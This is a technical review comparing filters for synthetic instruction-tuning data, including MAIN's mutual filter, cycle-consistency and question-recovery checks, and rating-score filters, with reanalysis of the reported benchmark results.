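Three rounds amount to six epochs of training on a small dataset. Yang and colleagues estimate that their method takes 5.3 GPU hours, compared with 5.0 for methods that train a reverse model and a rating model. These figures seem to leave out the work on the web texts. Yang and colleagues list the rival methods as needing no inference (running a trained model), although those methods also need a model to write the instructions.

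### From 502,000 web texts to 16,800 pairs

After the last round, the reverse model writes an instruction $\hat{I}'$ for each of about 502,000 passages from Falcon RefinedWeb, a large collection of English web text. In one published example, the passage is a report of a shooting. MAIN's instruction is to give details about the victim, the shooter and the events around the shooting, while a baseline method's instruction is only to write a brief article about it. The more specific instruction gives the forward model more information for regenerating the passage.

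The mutual filter then scores every pair. Yang and colleagues write $R_u$ for the web text and $\hat{R}'$ for the response that the forward model generates from $\hat{I}'$, and they print the score as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\hat{R}', R_u) = -\sum_i \log p(\hat{R}' \mid \hat{I}', R_u).$$

They keep the 16,800 pairs with the lowest scores and add the 3,200 seed pairs, which makes 20,000 training examples.

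The formula is ambiguous. The sum runs over $i$, but no $i$ appears in the term being summed, so it doesn't specify which tokens the model has to predict. It could mean the ordinary loss on the web text given the new instruction,

$$-\sum_i \log p(r_i \mid \hat{I}', r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}),$$

where $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the tokens of $R_u$. On this reading, $\hat{R}'$ stands for the model's predictions at each position, and $R_u$ appears after the bar because the model sees the earlier tokens of the web text. The forward model generates nothing. It force-decodes the pair, as Junczys-Dowmunt's models did.

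The formula could also describe a comparison with a regenerated response, closer to the check by Alberti and colleagues. The surrounding text supports this reading, since Yang and colleagues write that the forward model generates synthetic responses and that the recovered response "should closely resemble the original". But cross-entropy requires a probability distribution, which two finished texts don't provide. Taken literally, the formula measures how well a model predicts the regenerated text after seeing both the instruction and the web text, which would be an unusual way to compare the two texts.

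The choice affects which pairs the filter keeps. Suppose the web text is "In central Paris" and the new instruction is "Where is the Louvre?" The ordinary loss is 0.77 per token every time the filter runs. A forward model that writes its own answer might produce "On the right bank of the Seine", which is also correct but shares almost no words with the original, so a word-by-word comparison would reject the pair. On another run the model might write "In Paris", and the pair would pass. Yang and colleagues sample text at a temperature of 0.7, which allows this kind of variation.

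The September 2025 version of the paper still prints the formula in this form. It also links to a code repository, where anyone reproducing the results can check which score the program calculates. The ordinary loss is the more likely meaning, because that is what "cross-entropy" normally refers to in language-model training. It is also much faster to calculate, because a model can score all the tokens of an existing text in one pass but has to generate a new text one token at a time, and here it would have to generate 502,000 texts.

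Under either interpretation, the filter tests only one direction, from instruction to response. The reverse model writes the instruction but doesn't score it, so "mutual" describes the training loop better than the filter. In Junczys-Dowmunt's experiment, removing the penalty for disagreement between the two directions lowered the score by 1.3 BLEU points. Other filters for instruction data do test whether a model can recover the instruction from the response.

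### Related filters that make the choice explicit

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) presents GRAPE, a method that collects several responses to the same instruction from different models and keeps the one to which the model about to be trained gives the highest probability. This needs no generation if the responses already exist. In tests on maths, coding and logic problems, models trained on the selected responses scored up to 13.8 points higher than models trained only on responses from Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model available.

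There are two reasons not to apply that result directly to MAIN. First, GRAPE compares responses to the same instruction, so the instruction's difficulty affects all of them. MAIN ranks texts with different instructions against each other, and a plainly written text on a familiar subject will tend to have a low loss whatever the instruction. Second, Zhang and colleagues checked the final answers of their newly generated responses and removed invalid ones before selecting by probability. Nobody has applied such a check to the web texts in MAIN.

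*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* compares regenerated text with the original. It trains a forward and a reverse model in alternation, as MAIN does, but without seed pairs. It splits raw text into paragraphs and treats those with a question mark as questions and the rest as answers, and a model rewrites them in a suitable form. When the reverse model has written a question for an answer, the forward model answers that question. An encoder turns the original and regenerated answers into embeddings $\phi(a)$ and $\phi(\tilde{a})$, and the filter measures the distance between them:

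$$d = \lVert \phi(a) - \phi(\tilde{a}) \rVert_2.$$

"On the right bank of the Seine" would probably do better under this measure than in a comparison of words.

The filter also groups similar examples into 200 clusters and removes the worst 5% of each, so that it doesn't discard a whole subject that is hard to regenerate. It keeps about 95% of the pairs, whereas MAIN keeps about 3% of its pool. It is meant to remove a few bad pairs, and its measured effect is correspondingly small. On four of five datasets, the average test score was 0.3 to 0.9 points higher than with all the pairs, and on the fifth it was 0.07 points lower.

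### Summing or averaging the loss

MAIN's printed formula also adds up the loss over the tokens instead of averaging it, which puts long responses at a disadvantage. Consider two pairs scored with the ordinary loss:

| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 50 | 400 |
| Average loss per token | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Typical probability per token | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Summed loss | 60 | 240 |

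The forward model predicts the long response much better per token, so a filter that uses the average loss keeps that response first, while one that uses the summed loss keeps the short one first. To match the short response's summed loss, the long one would need an average loss of 0.15, or a typical token probability of 0.86, and few web texts are that predictable.

Because MAIN keeps only the best 3% of its pool, a preference for short texts could dominate the selection. The web passages that Li and colleagues used ranged from 600 to 3,000 characters. If tokens are about the same length throughout, the longest passages would tie with the shortest only if their loss per token were a fifth as large. Someone who follows the formula exactly would therefore train mostly on short responses, and their model would probably give shorter answers.

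An implementer can also get the average by accident, because standard loss functions in training software usually return the average over tokens. A program that calls one of them applies a different filter from the printed one. Junczys-Dowmunt explicitly divides by the number of words. *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (2025) makes a similar case for averaging in a filter based on a model's internal activations instead of losses, where sums also made the selection depend on length.

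Averaging is the better default, but the length of the input can bias it. *RICo* (2025) reports that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, tends to fall as the input gets longer, even when the added text is uninformative. In MAIN the input is the instruction, so a long-winded instruction might lower the loss on a response without fitting it any better. *RICo* corrects for this by measuring perplexity again with random, meaningless text of the same length in place of the input being evaluated. The difference between the two perplexities shows how much the input's content helped.

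How a response is divided into steps also affects the average. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used four common scores based on token probabilities to select five of 20 model-written solutions for each of 800 maths problems. All four scores favoured solutions with longer reasoning steps. The first token of a step is hard to predict because the reasoning could go in many directions at that point, and this low-probability token affects the average less when the step is long.

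In one example, the eight-token step "But again, only some cases are covered." has an average loss of 2.15, and its first token has a loss of 6.69. A 67-token step that also begins with "But again" has an average loss of only 0.41, although its first token has a loss of 5.48. Leaving out the first token of each step lowers the averages to about 1.51 and 0.33, which closes roughly a third of the gap. The rest of the gap comes from other tokens, including the second word of each step, which is also hard to predict.

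Wang and colleagues tested this correction and another that uses regression to remove the effect of how many first tokens a solution contains. Models trained on the corrected selections were on average about 6% and 9% more accurate than models trained with the best earlier score. They used long mathematical solutions, so the size of the effect may differ for web texts. But lists and short paragraphs also contain many first tokens, so a filter based on average loss could penalise them for the same reason.

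## Keeping pairs whose instruction can be recovered from the response

In this check, a model reads only the response and guesses which question it answers. A judge, usually another language-model prompt, then decides whether the guess matches the original instruction, and the filter keeps the pair if it does. MAIN's mutual filter works in the opposite direction, testing whether a model can recover the response from the instruction.

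Recovering the instruction from the response largely avoids the problem in the Louvre example, where a correct regenerated answer shared almost no words with the original. A detailed response usually makes the question clear, and two short questions are easier to compare than two long answers.

### The check on one pair

The table uses an invented instruction, "A train covers 180 km in 2 hours 30 minutes. What is its average speed?" It shows four possible responses and, for each, a plausible guess at the instruction.

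| Response | Guess at the question | Check | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train covers 180 km in 2.5 hours, and 180 / 2.5 = 72, so its average speed is 72 km/h. | What is the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2.5 hours? | Pass | Right |
| 2 hours 30 minutes is 2.3 hours. The train covers 180 km, and 180 / 2.3 = 78.3, so its average speed is 78.3 km/h. | What is the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2 hours 30 minutes? | Pass | Wrong |
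| 72 km/h. | What is 20 metres per second in km/h? | Fail | Right |
| The train has 180 seats, 72 of them in first class. | How many seats does the train have? | Fail | Off topic |

The judge follows a prompt such as the one in *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) and considers whether the two questions concern the same core topic, whether they have the same key elements and requirements, and whether an answer to one would also answer the other. The first response meets all three criteria.

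The second pair also passes, although its response wrongly converts 2 hours 30 minutes to 2.3 hours. The response restates the problem before making the mistake, and the judge compares only the questions. The boiling-point pair passes for the same reason, since "Water boils at 90 °C at sea level" is recognizable as an answer to the question about water, even though it is false. The wine pair fails because anyone who read only the response would guess a question about storing wine.

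A response of only "72 km/h" is correct but contains too little information to recover the question. The check therefore favours responses that repeat the question's details, and it often rejects short refusals.

### When a mistake changes the recovered question

Some wrong answers do lead a model to reconstruct a different question. In *InterrogateLLM*, Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) asked models to name the cast of a film, the author and year of a book, or the capital of a country. A model then reconstructed the question five times from each answer, and the answer's score was the average similarity of these reconstructions to the original question. They measured how often a correct answer scored higher than a false one, where 0.5 is chance. For answers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, with GPT-3 reconstructing the questions, the result was 0.81 on films, 0.80 on books and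 0.99 on capitals.

These tasks suit the check because the answer identifies the subject of the question. If a model lists the cast of the wrong film, the reconstructed question will probably name that other film. In the train example, the question can still be recovered from the response despite the arithmetic mistake.

In *CCQA*, Kim and Yoon (2025) tested the idea on problems more like the train example. They had small models write five solutions to each question. When no answer had a majority, another model regenerated the question from each solution, and they chose the solution whose regenerated question was closest to the original. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 36% of questions had no majority answer. For these questions, the most common answer was right 19.2% of the time, and the answer chosen by comparing questions was right 22.1% of the time.

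The gain was larger on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, from 36.9% to 48.0%. With five votes on a yes-or-no question, one answer must have a majority unless some solutions give neither answer, so part of this gain may come from avoiding unusable solutions. Kim and Yoon also found that small models could not regenerate questions properly without further training, so it makes sense to try the question-guessing model on a few pairs known to be good before using the check.

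To catch the wrong train answer, a filter has to compare answers as well. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency*, do this for questions about images. Their model regenerates the question from the image and answer, and the answer from the image and question. They combine the two similarities into

$$S = \sqrt{\text{Sim}(Q, Q') \times \text{Sim}(A, A')},$$

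where $Q'$ and $A'$ are the regenerated versions, and keep the top 20% of each type of data. A pair with a question similarity of 0.9 and an answer similarity of 0.4 scores 0.6. For numerical answers an embedding is too coarse, as with the two boiling points, so "72 km/h" and "78.3 km/h" need an exact comparison. The tests in the paper show that the model improved after training on 200,000 selected examples, but the original model had no extra data, so they do not measure what the filter added.

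A consistency check can also compare two responses with each other, without the question. In *On Domain-Adaptive Post-Training for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) have one model write a brief answer and a longer explanation to the same instruction, and keep the example if another model finds that they agree. This would catch the train mistake if only one of the two contained it.

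### Self-Verified Distillation

Lee and Liang use question recovery as the first of three checks on a model's own answers. They take questions from OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning problems, and discard the answers that come with them. The model they want to improve, in most experiments the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, writes $n$ solutions to each question and then judges them itself:

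1. **Cycle consistency:** it guesses the question from the solution and compares the guess with the original.
2. **Factuality:** it looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. **Correctness:** it works out its own solution and accepts the candidate only if it is complete and at least 95% correct.

The model repeats each stage $v$ times, and a solution must pass every time. For each question, Lee and Liang keep the first solution that passes and fine-tune the model on the resulting pairs. The wrong train answer would pass the first stage but should fail the second or third.

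They tested the trained models on two sets of problems in each subject. The table gives the mean change in percentage points from the original Qwen3-4B.

| Training data | Maths | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| $n=1$, $v=1$ | +3.2 | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| $n=1$, $v=5$ | +1.5 | +2.6 | +4.0 |
| $n=8$, $v=1$ | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
| $n=8$, $v=3$ | +4.1 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
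| $n=8$, $v=5$ | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |

The abstract gives gains of 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3 points for the last row, but these are sums over the two tests.

Training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse at coding. Its scores on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 45.1 to 43.0 and from 37.5 to 36.4. Training on unfiltered data improved the model in maths and science, so the case for filtering there depends on how much more the model improves with filtered data.

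Strict voting needs many samples. Suppose the model solves a question half the time, and each vote accepts a correct solution with a probability of 95%. At $v=5$, a solution faces 15 votes, and a correct one passes them all with a probability of $0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$ if the votes are independent. One sample then produces a correct training pair for 23% of such questions. With eight samples, the figure rises to

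$$1 - (1 - 0.5 \times 0.46)^8 \approx 88\%.$$

Lee and Liang attribute the weak maths result at $n=1$ and $v=5$ to the filter leaving too little data. That is plausible, but they do not report how many solutions each setting accepted. In coding, by contrast, stricter voting on a single sample helped, even though coding started with only 9,168 questions and maths with 53,125.

Repeated votes are less useful against mistakes that the model makes consistently. If Qwen3-4B treated 2 hours 30 minutes as 2.3 hours, it might accept the wrong answer to the train problem in all 15 votes. Extra samples also give a wrong solution more chances to pass the check.

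The maths gain of 8.4 points may overstate the benefit of filtering because it depends heavily on the 2026 AIME, a pair of exams with 30 problems in total. With eight samples, the model scored 61.0 on it at both $v=1$ and $v=3$, below the 62.3 from unfiltered training. It scored 69.3 at $v=5$. On the four maths tests that Lee and Liang used to choose between checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), the mean gain was 5.0 points with the strictest filter and 3.8 without a filter. All their training runs used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much scores vary between runs.

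Keeping every accepted solution instead of one per question reduced the held-out maths gain from 8.4 to 4.9 points, despite the larger dataset. Lee and Liang suggest that the extra solutions may be repetitive or of lower quality, or may give too much weight to questions with many accepted solutions.

### What the cycle-consistency stage adds

Lee and Liang tested whether three stages were better than one by replacing them with a short prompt that asks only whether the answer is accurate and correct. With $n=8$ and $v=5$ in both cases, the mean gain on the held-out maths tests was 4.9 points with the short prompt and 8.4 with the three stages.

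This comparison does not isolate the effect of cycle consistency. The three stages require 15 favourable verdicts, while the simple prompt requires five. The correctness prompt in the third stage is also much stricter than the simple one, because the judge must work out a solution and reject anything incomplete. Either difference could explain the gain even if recovering the question contributed nothing. The appendix reports experiments that vary $n$, $v$ and the rule for choosing among accepted solutions, but none that removes only the cycle-consistency stage. Measuring that stage's contribution would require running the other two stages alone and training on the same number of pairs.

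The missing experiment also matters because cycle consistency takes more model calls than any other stage. Each vote takes two calls, one to guess the question and one to compare the guess with the original, while a vote in any other stage takes one. With eight samples and five votes, checking one question can take 160 calls, half of them for cycle consistency. That stage alone could need 4.25 million calls for the 53,125 maths questions.

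The closest evidence comes from *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which designed the three stages to screen answers to unsolved Stack Exchange questions and tested them on 500 model-written answers to exam questions with known solutions. With OpenAI's o3 as judge, the correctness prompt alone accepted 50% of the right answers, and 22% of the answers it accepted were right. When o3 ran all three stages once, they accepted 42% of the right answers, and 24% of the accepted answers were right. These percentages imply that the two added stages removed about 30 wrong answers and 5 right ones. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge, adding the stages left the share of accepted answers that were right at about 15%. The comparison can't isolate the effect of cycle consistency because it adds the factuality stage at the same time.

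Nie and colleagues also found that some answers failed at each of the three stages, and conclude that each stage adds meaningful filtering. But an answer that fails at the first stage never reaches the third, which might have rejected it anyway.

Passing all three stages is weak evidence that an answer to a very hard question is right. People checked 91 answers to unsolved questions, all of which had passed a stricter version with repeated votes, and found 10 correct. Many of the others cited references that do not exist. An invented reference can be on topic, so recovering the question from the answer would not expose it.

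### Recovery as a training signal

*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* uses recovery to train its models before it filters anything. Its loop resembles MAIN's, but it has no seed pairs. The reverse model therefore learns to recover each question only from a model-written answer, and the forward model learns to recover each text only from a model-written question. This corresponds to setting $\alpha$ to 1 in MAIN's losses.

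As in MAIN, a useless answer can mislead the reverse model, but the forward model isn't penalized for writing it. A wrong but relevant answer does little harm even to the reverse model, because it identifies the question about as well as a right one. The final dataset includes the model-written answers, so false ones can end up in it.

The paper compares this method with instruction backtranslation that used 5%, 10% or 20% of the original pairs as seed data. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on knowledge and reasoning tests after training on each dataset, without the optional filter.

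| Dataset | Best backtranslation result | Recovery training | All original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 50.8 | 53.2 | 55.0 |
| Dolly | 48.0 | 51.1 | 53.5 |
| Open Assistant | 50.8 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| WikiHow | 49.6 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| Medical questions | 63.2 | 63.0 | 62.6 |

Before this training, the model scored 47.1 on the general tests and 58.9 on the medical ones. On four of the five datasets, recovery training scored 1 to 3 points higher than the best of six backtranslation runs, and on the fifth it scored slightly lower. GPT-4o mini wrote the missing halves of the "original" pairs for Open Assistant and WikiHow, so matching the last column for those two datasets means matching data that another model partly wrote.

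The gain may not come from recovery alone. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* also uses the questions in a corpus, which backtranslation often discards, so its training data may cover more kinds of instruction. Repeating the loop for three rounds steadily improved results on Dolly, whose instructions cover many tasks, but made little difference on most other datasets.

GPT-4o mini also rated the relevance of 500 pairs from each method on a scale of 0 to 10. Recovery training had the highest average on all five datasets. On Dolly, it averaged 9.90, compared with 9.54 for the best backtranslation run. These ratings measure whether the question and answer fit each other, so the boiling-point pair could get a 10.

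## Unfiltered, score-filtered and mutually filtered data compared

In the only known experiment with all three kinds of data, Yang and colleagues got the best model from mutually filtered data, followed by unfiltered data and then score-filtered data. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and several other experiments favour filtering by rating scores.

### The three-way test

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20,000 examples in each condition. The same reverse model wrote the instructions for the web texts in all three sets, so only the choice of pairs should differ. Presumably each set combined 16,800 web pairs with the 3,200 seed pairs, and the unfiltered web pairs were chosen at random. If so, the unfiltered set is a fair baseline for both filters.

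| | No filter | Score-based filter | Mutual filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 56.40 | 55.26 | 58.20 |
| IFEval, prompt-level strict | 19.41 | 17.63 | 20.22 |
| IFEval, prompt-level loose | 23.11 | 20.21 | 23.36 |
| IFEval, instruction-level strict | 29.74 | 29.11 | 31.17 |
| IFEval, instruction-level loose | 34.17 | 33.72 | 35.37 |

The paper's table of these results appears to swap two labels, compared with its corrected main results. It lists 23.11 as instruction-level strict accuracy and 29.74 as prompt-level loose accuracy. A score of 23.11% corresponds to 125 of IFEval's 541 prompts, but no whole number of prompts gives 29.74%, so the table above switches the two labels. The prompt-level figures for the two filters don't match whole numbers of prompts either, so they may be averages over several runs or contain copying errors.

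The order is the same in all five rows, but the rows are not independent. The four IFEval measures score the same responses, and AlpacaEval tests the same trained models, so if one model happened to turn out well, all five of its figures could rise.

### How much of the difference could be chance

On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, with each verdict again treated as a plain win or loss, the standard error of the unfiltered model's win rate is

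$$\sqrt{\frac{0.564 \times 0.436}{805}} \approx 0.0175,$$

or 1.75 percentage points. The other two win rates have almost the same standard error. For the difference between two of them, treated as independent, it is about $1.75 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.5$ points.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual filter minus score-based filter | +2.9 | −1.9 to +7.8 |
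| Mutual filter minus no filter | +1.8 | −3.0 to +6.6 |
| Score-based filter minus no filter | −1.1 | −6.0 to +3.7 |

All three intervals include zero. In this calculation, a gap would need to be about 4.8 points to stand out from chance. The IFEval results are no clearer. On prompt-level strict accuracy, the two filters differ by 2.6 points, or about 14 prompts, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. The mutual filter leads no filter by about four prompts.

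Paired data could narrow these intervals, because all three models answered the same prompts. Some prompts are easy for every model and some are hard for every model, and neither kind helps to tell two models apart. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the first model wins, and $c$ the number on which only the second wins. The test statistic is then

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and a value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Between the two filters, $b-c$ is about 24. The gap would be significant if the verdicts differed on no more than about 150 of the 805 prompts. If the two models' verdicts were unrelated, they would differ on about 396. For the mutual filter against no filter, the limit is only about 55 prompts, which is a lot of agreement to expect from two separately trained models that sample their answers.

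The averages in the paper aren't enough to work out $b$ and $c$, but anyone who runs a comparison like this can count them from the individual verdicts. However, pairing doesn't account for chance in training. Fine-tuning on the same data with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model, and only repeated training runs can measure that variation.

The evidence for the mutual filter is somewhat better on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 44.1% without the filter to 45.4% with it. Because MMLU has about 14,000 questions, this gain is roughly twice its standard error, before allowing for variation between training runs. The gain was largest in science, technology and maths (42.7% to 45.5%) and smallest in the social sciences (46.7% to 47.2%). They suggest that the instruction determines the response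 more tightly in technical subjects, so the forward model can recover good responses more easily. They did not include the score-based filter in this comparison.

*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* also supports filtering by consistency. Besides the small gains in test accuracy, training on its filtered data gave better results on AlpacaEval than training on its unfiltered data. The reference model in that comparison was trained on all the original pairs. The experiment did not include a score-based filter either.

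### The training loop matters more than the filter

Either MAIN's training loop or its filter could account for the quality of the final model. Yang and colleagues varied the number of rounds in the loop and measured the win rate of the final Llama-2-7B model, apparently applying the mutual filter each time.

| Rounds of the loop | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.11 |
| 2 | 55.72 |
| 3 | 58.20 |
| 4 | 55.89 |
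| 5 | 55.60 |
| 10 | 54.41 |
| 15 | 54.29 |
| 20 | 54.52 |

With filtering, going from one round to three added 8.1 points, more than three standard errors. Adding the filter after three rounds gained 1.8 points. Unfiltered pairs from three rounds produced a model 6.3 points better than filtered pairs from one round. These comparisons don't fully separate the effect of extra rounds from that of filtering, because extra rounds also train the forward model, which may then score pairs more accurately. Without an unfiltered run after one round, we can't tell how much of the 8.1 points came from better scoring.

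Even without the filter, MAIN would have beaten its rivals in the main comparison on Llama-2-7B. The best rival, Dog Instruct, had a win rate of 52.35, about four points below MAIN's unfiltered result. The complete method led the best rival by 5.9 points on Llama-2-7B, 3.2 on Mistral-7B and 7.4 on Qwen2.5-14B. These leads combine the effects of the loop and the filter, so they don't show how much the filter adds.

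Another problem is that Yang and colleagues seem to have chosen three rounds because it gave the highest win rate on the same AlpacaEval prompts they used to compare the filters. The highest of eight noisy results is probably partly luck, which would favour the mutual filter here because these models were trained on mutually filtered pairs. After two and four rounds, the filtered models scored 55.72 and 55.89, both below the 56.40 for unfiltered pairs after three rounds. It would be fairer to train an unfiltered model for each number of rounds, or to choose the number on a separate set of prompts.

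### Earlier evidence in favour of rating scores

Li and colleagues found a clear benefit from filtering by rating score when they introduced instruction backtranslation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on increasing numbers of web pairs, either unfiltered or with a minimum rating of 4 or 4.5. At each size, all three conditions used the same number of pairs and training steps. Adding highly rated pairs improved the win rate, but adding unfiltered pairs did not.

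Li and colleagues also tested the web pairs with and without the seed data. Without the seed data, adding unfiltered pairs left the model no better or made it worse, while adding highly rated pairs improved it. But the highly rated pairs alone were no better than seed pairs. Combining the two produced the large improvement, which Li and colleagues attribute to the seed data's assistant style and the web data's wider range of subjects.

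The difference appeared as a trend over several dataset sizes, which is stronger evidence than one pair of win rates. The individual results may still be noisy, since win rates in the paper's other comparisons have standard errors of about 3 points, as expected from a test of around 250 prompts.

A later experiment added a rewriting step. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, generated instructions for passages from Dolma, an open collection of web text. A 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, fine-tuned on 3,200 seed pairs, rated the resulting pairs. The filter kept only pairs rated 5, which were 13.6% of the pool. A chat version of the same base model then rewrote each passage to answer its instruction more directly.

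| Web data used for training | 7B model, 12,800 pairs | 70B model, 51,200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 71.70 | 87.42 |
| Rewritten | 73.44 | 90.52 |
| Filtered, then rewritten | 74.38 | 91.74 |

Filtering before rewriting added 0.94 points for the smaller model and 1.22 for the larger one. The standard errors of these differences are about 2.2 and 1.4 points, so neither gain is clear. Rewriting the filtered pairs helped more, adding 2.68 and 4.32 points, and the larger model's gain is almost three standard errors. Every training set was filtered, rewritten or both, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would improve ordinary web pairs.

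The benefit of filtering also disappeared when Nguyen and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter models on AlpacaEval 2.0, the later version, which corrects for length. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the win rate was 17.44% for rewriting alone and 16.68% for both steps; with Claude 3 Opus, it was 21.54% and 19.09%. The filtered responses were slightly longer after rewriting, averaging 468 tokens against 449, which could have helped them in the first test. But length can't explain the whole reversal, because filtering also lowered the win rates in the second test before the correction.

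Nguyen and colleagues put less weight on the second test because most of the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo are close together. That is reasonable, but the differences in the first test are small too. On these two tests, rewriting usually seems to matter more than filtering, and it is unclear whether filtering still helps after rewriting.

The clearest result for a score-based filter comes from reinforcement learning, a different kind of training in which a model tries to solve a problem and receives a reward if it reaches the target answer. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way on model-written reasoning problems. Its score-based filter sampled several solutions to each problem, had a reward model rate them, and used the lowest rating as the problem's score. A second filter kept a problem only if its target answer matched the most common answer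 among sampled solutions.

| Problems used for training | Number | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5,000 | 53.0 |
| Reward-model score | 2,419 | 56.2 |
| Matching answers | 2,926 | 57.2 |

As in MAIN, the consistency filter did best, but here score-filtered data also beat unfiltered data, with fewer than half as many problems. The gap between the two filters is harder to interpret because their filtered sets differ in size. The results also may not carry over to supervised fine-tuning, because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own solutions instead of learning to reproduce given responses.

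### Why the results might disagree

One plausible explanation for the disagreement between MAIN and the original backtranslation experiments is that MAIN's instructions are cleaner. If most pairs are already good, a filter has fewer bad ones to remove. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare instructions written for the same 1,000 web texts. GPT-4 preferred MAIN's instruction in 69.3% of cases and the one from Li and colleagues' method in 12.1%.

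The win rates also suggest that the instructions make a large difference. On Llama-2-7B, Yang and colleagues' reproduction of the original method, including its score-based filter, reached 41.02. A score-based filter applied to MAIN's instructions reached 55.26, with the same source of web text and number of examples. If the two filters worked the same way, most of the 14-point difference must come from the instructions.

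Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on preferences between responses. They tested a reward-model filter on three sources of instructions:

| Source of instructions | Average win rate without filter | With filter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 46.8 | 50.7 | 3.9 |
| Written by a model directly | 47.4 | 49.1 | 1.7 |
| Written by a model after planning | 53.9 | 54.7 | 0.8 |

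The filter added less when the unfiltered data performed better. Yu and colleagues attribute the largest gain to noise in the human-written instructions. The pattern fits that explanation, but three sources are too few to establish a rule.

It is less obvious that MAIN's pairs were clean enough to make a good rating model useless. Li and colleagues tested their raters on 250 hand-labelled pairs, of which 20% were good. The second-round model found 44% of the good pairs, and 52% of the pairs it selected were good. It must therefore have accepted about 10% of the bad ones. With the same error rates, a pool that was 60% good would yield a selection that was

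$$\frac{0.44 \times 0.60}{0.44 \times 0.60 + 0.10 \times 0.40} \approx 87\%$$

good. That would still be a large improvement. At 90% good, the selection would be about 98% good, leaving much less to gain. Clean data can make a filter unnecessary, but it can't by itself make a filter worse than random selection. For that, the filter has to prefer pairs that are less useful for training. The 1.1-point loss in MAIN may be chance, though, in which case only the absence of a gain needs explaining.

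The difference in web text is a weaker explanation. Li and colleagues used ClueWeb, which favours popular pages, while Yang and colleagues used Falcon RefinedWeb. Nguyen and colleagues compared 3,200 filtered pairs from each of ClueWeb, C4 and two parts of Dolma, and the win rates ranged only from 66.83 to 68.04. This suggests that the source matters little after filtering, but they didn't test Falcon RefinedWeb. Unfiltered pairs could also differ more between sources, since a messier source gives the filter more to remove.

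The rating models may have differed more than the web texts. Yang and colleagues blame their score-based result on a rating model that learned from the seed pairs and was never trained specifically to score pairs. But Li and colleagues trained their raters in much the same way and still got better results with filtering than without it, so the type of training can't be the whole explanation. The amount of training may matter, because Li and colleagues' first-round model found only 9% of the good pairs, while their second-round model found 44%. GPT-4 found 92%, and 88% of the pairs it selected were good.

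A better rater also seemed to produce a better training set. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 pairs chosen by each rater, the win rates were 35.7 with the first-round model as rater, 37.7 with the second-round model and 41.0 with GPT-4. With standard errors of about 3 points, these results are only weak evidence of an advantage for GPT-4. If the rater in MAIN resembled the first-round model, it may have been too weak to show what a good score-based filter can do.

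*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* tests whether datasets with higher ratings produce more accurate models. For seven versions of each dataset, it compares GPT-4o mini's average relevance rating with the accuracy of the model trained on that version. The correlations range from 0.65 to 0.90, but some depend heavily on one version. On Dolly, the correlation is 0.74 with all seven versions but only about 0.08 without the one from recovery training, which had both the highest rating and the highest accuracy. Even a strong correlation between datasets would not show that the ratings can pick the best pairs within a dataset.

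The experiments also used different baselines. Li and colleagues compared equal numbers of highly rated and unfiltered web pairs. Nguyen and colleagues' unfiltered pairs had already been rewritten, which may have fixed many of the faults a filter would otherwise remove. In MAIN, seed pairs made up 16% of the filtered training set. If all three sets included them, every model could have learned an assistant's style from these pairs, leaving less for a filter to improve.

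Absolute win rates vary too much between papers to show which kind of data is best. Nguyen and colleagues report a win rate of 74.38 for their complete method on Llama-2-7B, but Yang and colleagues' reproduction reached only 50.37 with the same base and reference models. Nguyen and colleagues used 70-billion-parameter models to write instructions, rate pairs and rewrite responses. For their smaller model, they also tried three training lengths and reported the best result. MAIN mentions their filter but not the rewriting, so the reproduction may have left out the rewriting.

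The main explanation could be tested directly by generating instructions with MAIN's reverse model after one round and after three, then training on unfiltered, score-filtered and mutually filtered pairs from each. The web texts, rating model, seed pairs and training settings would stay the same. If cleaner instructions explain the disagreement, the score-based filter should help after one round and add little after three. If the filter doesn't help in either case, the rating model is the more likely cause.

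## Why a score-based filter can do worse than no filter

Yang and colleagues' score-filtered model did slightly worse than their unfiltered one. Chance could explain that gap, but a score-based filter can also leave worse training data than a random subset of the same size would provide. This happens when the filter discards useful pairs at a higher rate than useless ones.

### How often the rating model is wrong

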